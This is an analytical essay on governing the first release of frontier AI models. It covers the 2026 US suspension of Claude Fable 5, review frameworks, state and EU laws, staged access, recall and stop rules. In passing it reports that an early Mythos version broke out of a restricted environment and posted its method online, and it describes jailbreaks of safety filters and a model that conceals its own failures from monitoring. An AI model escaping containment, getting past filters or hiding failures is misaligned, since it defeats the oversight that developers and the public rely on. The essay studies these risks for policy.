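On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability, set a threshold for which models needed review, and design a voluntary review framework, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to a clause quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

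Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had so far given only verbal evidence.

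The order relied on export controls. The Commerce Department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules cited concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. A more basic problem is that someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, but the rules do not count potential access to a technology as releasing it, so the legal basis was weak. Someone sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the order.

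The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

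*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request, though the company objected to this becoming the long-term default. *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* adds that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after more testing by CAISI.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
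|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An export control order | None, only a request |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before the public release |
| What officials assessed | One reported way past Fable's safeguards, then the repaired safeguards | Hacking risk, with further tests by CAISI |
| How long it took | 14 days until some US organisations regained Mythos, and 18 until the controls on Fable ended | 13 days from limited preview to public release |
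| How it ended | Fable returned worldwide on July 1, with a new filter | The public got access on July 9 |

Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to attack Fable's safeguards. This review evidently did not settle whether the government would accept the release. The company then defended Fable largely by showing that other models could do the same things. A developer whose first system was far ahead of every other could not use that defence, and would probably need more than 18 days to build a different one.

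In August the administration finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework allows 30 days for review before release, limits employees' access to the model during that time, and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so employees could have used a model for months before the review began.

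The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. A powerful first release on the developer's own servers would probably qualify, even if the company earned little. The framework excludes models with openly published weights, so a newcomer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which is the one kind of release that nobody can take back. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished.

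### Duties before release in law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says they deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the day of release, the developer must publish a basic report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A "large" developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk before release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Only large developers can be fined under the law.

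SSI has no product, so unless it has other income or a rich affiliate, it would count as small. It could spend billions of investors' dollars training a superintelligence, then release it with little more than a description of its intended uses. The revenue threshold sensibly spares start-ups with minor products from paperwork, but here it exempts the developer with the weakest evidence. A threshold based on spending or money raised would work better.

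New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and made the law much more like California's, with the same $500 million threshold.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which may be long before release. It must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice normally sends regulators a full safety report by the time of release. The Commission can ask questions and, since August 2026, impose fines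 and order a model off the market, but the developer does not need its approval before release.

| Law | Threshold | What a developer with no earlier model must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Publish a basic report, if it has little revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same, from 2027 |
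| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue threshold | Notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks, if it offers the model in the EU |

The computing thresholds would cover most developers who go straight to a powerful system, but if SSI's unusual approach needs far less computation, its system might fall below both. The EU partly addresses this, because the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities.

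Duties to publish also depend on enforcement. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in July that SpaceXAI may have broken California's law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required report. According to the Center for AI Safety, Illinois goes further than the others by requiring yearly independent audits. But these audits are not tied to releases, so a company's first system could reach the public before its first audit.

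### The case for an outside veto

Even a careful company has a reason to accept too much risk, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. In the earlier worked example, release was worthwhile only if the chance that the system was unsafe was below about 0.99%. Now suppose the company gets the whole benefit of 100 but can lose at most 500 of the 10,000, since a bankrupt company cannot pay more. From its point of view, release breaks even at a risk of

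100 ÷ (100 + 500) ≈ 17%.

Good intentions may bring that figure down, but an outside body with a veto would not have the same incentive in the first place.

A veto causes delay and sometimes blocks safe systems. Suppose a 30-day review catches half of all unsafe systems and wrongly blocks one safe system in 20. If waiting loses 10 a year, as in the example, a 30-day delay loses about 0.8. For a system with a 2% chance of being unsafe, the review prevents an expected loss of 100 and loses about 5 in benefits by blocking safe systems, so it is well worth doing. For a minor update with the same benefit and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the review prevents an expected loss of only 0.5 and loses nearly 6 in total. The argument for an outside veto is therefore much stronger for first releases and large jumps than for the updates that companies release every few weeks.

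Expertise is a harder problem. If Anthropic's account is right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a capability also found in much weaker models. Officials may have had other evidence, but they published none. But the British institute's quick success against GPT-5.6 shows that a government can employ people who are very good at testing models. A completely new kind of system would be difficult for any outside reviewer to assess, since the developer's staff would know far more about it.

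The most serious drawback may be political. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models. Under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give a friendly political party early access. Conservatives and free-market groups have made related complaints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime, and the International Center for Law & Economics's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that it could favour established companies. A newcomer would be especially vulnerable because it has no other product to sell while it waits and cannot prepare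 for a classified test.

These objections are mostly to a veto without rules. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

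A law of this kind also has to settle what happens if the reviewers run out of time. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When the maker of thalidomide applied in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. For AI, a missed deadline could reasonably count as approval for a minor update, but a first release should require explicit approval.

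## Limiting and widening the first release

A reviewer can approve a first release that is limited to a few users and a few permissions. The developer can watch what happens and add more of both later. If something goes wrong, the developer can withdraw access, provided it still controls the system.

### Ways to make a release smaller

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes restrictions that a developer could impose on a released model after finding it more dangerous than expected. A developer can also impose most of them on the first day and relax them later. This is easier than adding them after release, because nobody depends yet on what the developer is withholding.

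| What the developer limits | Example | Harm this mainly reduces | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Fifty vetted researchers | Misuse by strangers | Faults in the system, and stolen accounts |
| Uses | Checking the customer's own software | Errors in work that lives depend on | Users who lie about their purpose |
| Tools | No internet access, and read-only files | Harm the system causes by itself | Dangerous advice that a person carries out |
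| Volume | A cap on requests per hour | Spam, automated attacks and copying of the model's abilities | A single dangerous answer |
| What users receive | A finished software patch, with no way to prompt the model | Attempts to steer the model towards harm | Faulty results that nobody checks |
| Where the model runs | The developer's own servers | Harm that would continue after a recall | Theft of the weights |

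The right limits depend on the harm the developer fears. If one answer could help somebody make a poison, a cap on requests does little good. If the main worry is that the model will escape from its restricted environment, limiting its tools matters more than limiting its number of users.

A cap on volume can also limit what a system can do. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap after a long period of safe use. Programs that let the model work alone had been hitting the old cap and stalling a few minutes into each hour. Under the higher cap they run properly, and people use them for political sabotage and industrial spying. A developer should therefore treat a higher cap as a new ability and test it before offering it.

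Giving users only finished results is a newer idea. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background. The customer submits its own software and gets back a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. The customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. This seems a very good option for a first release when the customer can check the result, as with a patch, but less good for something like strategic advice.

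### Published weights and recall

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all of these limits. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it on their own computers, where the developer has no logs and cannot enforce a cap. The developer can delete its own copy and change the licence, but the other copies will still work. O'Brien and colleagues left models with published weights out of their proposal because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A developer can host a model for a year before publishing its weights, but it cannot restore the limits after publishing them.

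A hosted model is much easier to recall. Anthropic received the American restrictions at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The recall also had to cover access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell the models on their own cloud services. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

Deciding to recall a model is usually harder than carrying out the recall. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers depended on either by then. Switching off a model can do serious harm once hospitals and banks have built it into their work. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree with such customers in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary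 software or human staff.

If a developer withdraws its first release, it has no older model to offer as a replacement. Its contracts should therefore rule out any use in which suddenly losing the system would endanger people. This excludes some valuable uses, but it leaves the developer free to switch the system off.

The developer also has to decide who can order a recall. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. A developer could similarly let any of several people suspend access but require an independent review before restoring it. During a small first release, delaying a needed suspension could be much worse than losing a few days of use to a mistaken one.

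After a recall, criminals still have the instructions they got, faulty code stays in customers' products, and rivals may have trained their own models on the recalled model's answers. The developer needs logs to investigate what happened. Anthropic keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of them. Those records should help it investigate attacks discovered quickly, but most would be gone if a plot were discovered after 18 months.

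### The partner release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was not strictly a first release, because Anthropic had already released many weaker models, but it was much better at hacking than they were. The Decoder reports that in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Mythos also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

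On April 7, 2026, after the 24-hour review and six weeks of staff use, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos generally available. Anthropic noted in its system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The policy's assessments covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Anthropic held the model back mainly because of hacking, which it assessed separately. A newcomer's list of dangers will probably have gaps too, so the newcomer could adopt a general rule to keep access limited whenever staff find a dangerous ability they have no adequate safeguard for.

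Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations with important software got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic committed to providing up to $100 million of free use.

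These terms limited who could use Mythos and for what. Anthropic also warned partners not to leave the model unsupervised where it could do harm that was hard to reverse. The Decoder describes an early version that broke out of a restricted environment and posted details of its method on public websites.

Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a weaker model first. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with filters that block high-risk hacking requests. During training, Anthropic had experimented with ways to reduce this model's hacking ability specifically. The trial was probably a good test of how often the filters block honest users. It was a poorer test of how well they resist serious attackers, who have less reason to spend months getting past filters on a weaker model.

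According to the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious.

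Fixing the flaws took longer. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Many of those reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The partner release therefore gave defenders a head start that many could not fully use. The head start was also short, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

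### From partners to the public

On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

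Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. Fable's filters pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is still consistent with about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar effort. A hundred outsiders working ten hours each would add another 1,000 hours in a day. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. That may have been a reasonable standard, but neither the May update nor the June 2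 announcement specified a test that the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in a week.

The partners' experience could not have settled that question, because vetted security teams have no reason to attack the safeguards. Their work confirmed how capable the model was and gave software makers time to fix flaws, but the evidence about the filters came from hired attackers and earlier public models. Staging access after a jump in ability can therefore reduce harm from a known danger without doing much to show that a public release would be safe.

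A developer with no earlier model could not have tried the filters on Opus 4.7 or used Opus 4.8 to answer the blocked requests. It could instead open the filtered system to a few thousand members of the public and pay people to attack it under the same conditions.

Staged access can also end with some capabilities still restricted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September, Fable 5.1 went to the public while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners. The next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that they are the same underlying model, and that Fable's safeguards limit what it will do in risky areas. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced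 models so that safety measures could keep up.

### A schedule for widening access

Anthropic widened access from about 200 organisations to the users of a product that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. It could justify such a large step only by relying on its filters. A developer with less confidence in its filters can widen access in proportion to the use that has already gone well.

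Suppose people have used a system N times without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The expected number of failures in the next M uses is then at most

M × 3/N = 3M/N.

To keep this below one, M has to be less than N/3, so each step can add at most a third of all the use so far. Each step multiplies the total by 4/3. The number of steps, k, needed to get from a million uses to a billion is given by

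(4/3)ᵏ = 1,000, so k = ln 1,000 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 24.

| Steps completed | Total uses without a serious failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Most uses in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 3 per million | 330,000 |
| 8 | 10 million | 3 per 10 million | 3.3 million |
| 16 | 100 million | 3 per 100 million | 33 million |
| 24 | 1 billion | 3 per billion | 330 million |

If each step takes two weeks, the whole schedule takes 48 weeks. A developer starting from the 30,000 sessions in the drug-design trial would need 36 steps. If a serious failure occurs, the developer should stop, repair the system and begin a new count.

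This schedule keeps the number of failures small, but it doesn't prevent them. By the formula for clean periods used earlier, someone who knows nothing else about the system should give each step a 75% chance of passing without a failure. The chance that all 24 steps pass without one is only about 1 in 1,000. Such a high chance of failure may be acceptable if a serious failure means a deleted database, but it is far too high if it means a catastrophe. To keep the expected number of catastrophes in each step below 1 in 50,000, a step could add only one 150,000th of the use so far, and getting from a million uses to a billion would take about a million steps. A developer therefore has to show in some other way that the system will stay within such a limit.

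### Late and hidden harm

The schedule also assumes that uses are independent, that the developer sees every failure, and that new users behave like earlier ones. Uses stop being independent if someone posts a working jailbreak online, because one failure can then become thousands within a day. New users stop behaving like earlier ones when the developer moves from vetted partners to the public. Even a billion uses by honest security teams would reveal little about what criminals could do with the system. The developer should therefore start a new count whenever it admits a different kind of user or gives the system a new tool.

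Delay in discovering failures causes a different problem. Suppose each step takes two weeks but a failure takes twelve weeks to discover. By the time the developer learns of the first failure, it has completed six more steps, and total use has grown by a factor of (4/3)⁶, or about 5.6. On average, four or five more failures have happened by then but have not been discovered. With an 18-month delay, the developer would reach a billion uses about seven months before anyone learned of a failure that happened on the first day.

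The developer could wait twelve weeks after each step before starting the next, but the schedule would then take about six and a half years. Watching for early signs of harm, such as attempts at misuse, is faster but works only for harms that have such signs.

Some failures may also go undetected. If monitoring catches one failure in ten, a record with no visible failures is compatible with a true failure rate of 30/N, and each step can add only a thirtieth of the use so far. Getting from a million uses to a billion then takes about 211 steps, or about eight years at two weeks each. A developer can estimate how much its monitoring misses by planting harmless test failures and counting how many it catches. But if a model conceals its own failures, planted ones may be much easier to catch than real ones, and the developer will then underestimate how much it misses.

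### Stop rules

A developer that has spent a year widening access will have customers and revenue, which give it an incentive to interpret bad news too favorably. Writing stop rules before the release guards against this. A useful rule specifies something staff can observe, a number or event that triggers the rule, an action and a deadline.

| Condition | Action | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets the system to complete a harmless stand-in for weapons work that it failed in every test | Close all access within an hour, and reopen only after outside review | Yes |
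| 30 or more flagged actions in 10,000 sessions, when the forecast was 20 | Add no users until staff can explain the excess | Yes |
| Monitoring fails for ten minutes | Access closes automatically | Yes |
| Staff become aware of significant new risks | Review the release | No, because nobody has defined "significant" and a review may change nothing |

The rule about monitoring matters because a broken monitor produces the same clean record as a safe system.

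Published conditions are often vaguer. When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This condition sets a date but no measure of progress, so nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic had met it.

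After the Fable recall, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. These scores are a good basis for a stop rule, but the company's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" once it confirms the severity, which need not mean cutting off access. A stricter rule would suspend access when a jailbreak reached a stated score, before any attack.

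O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a response that would start earlier. When there is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skill to design, the company calls an emergency meeting. It then keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to an older model. After a first release, there is no older model to go back to, so everyone else would lose access altogether. It would also be safer to suspend access before the meeting, since the people at the meeting might decide to wait.

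Even a good stop rule will sometimes stop a safe release. In the example with flagged actions, a system that behaves exactly as forecast has about a 2% chance of reaching 30 flags. If the developer applies that rule once in each of 24 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. The developer should plan time for such a pause, because managers who have promised customers a date will be tempted to ignore the alarm.
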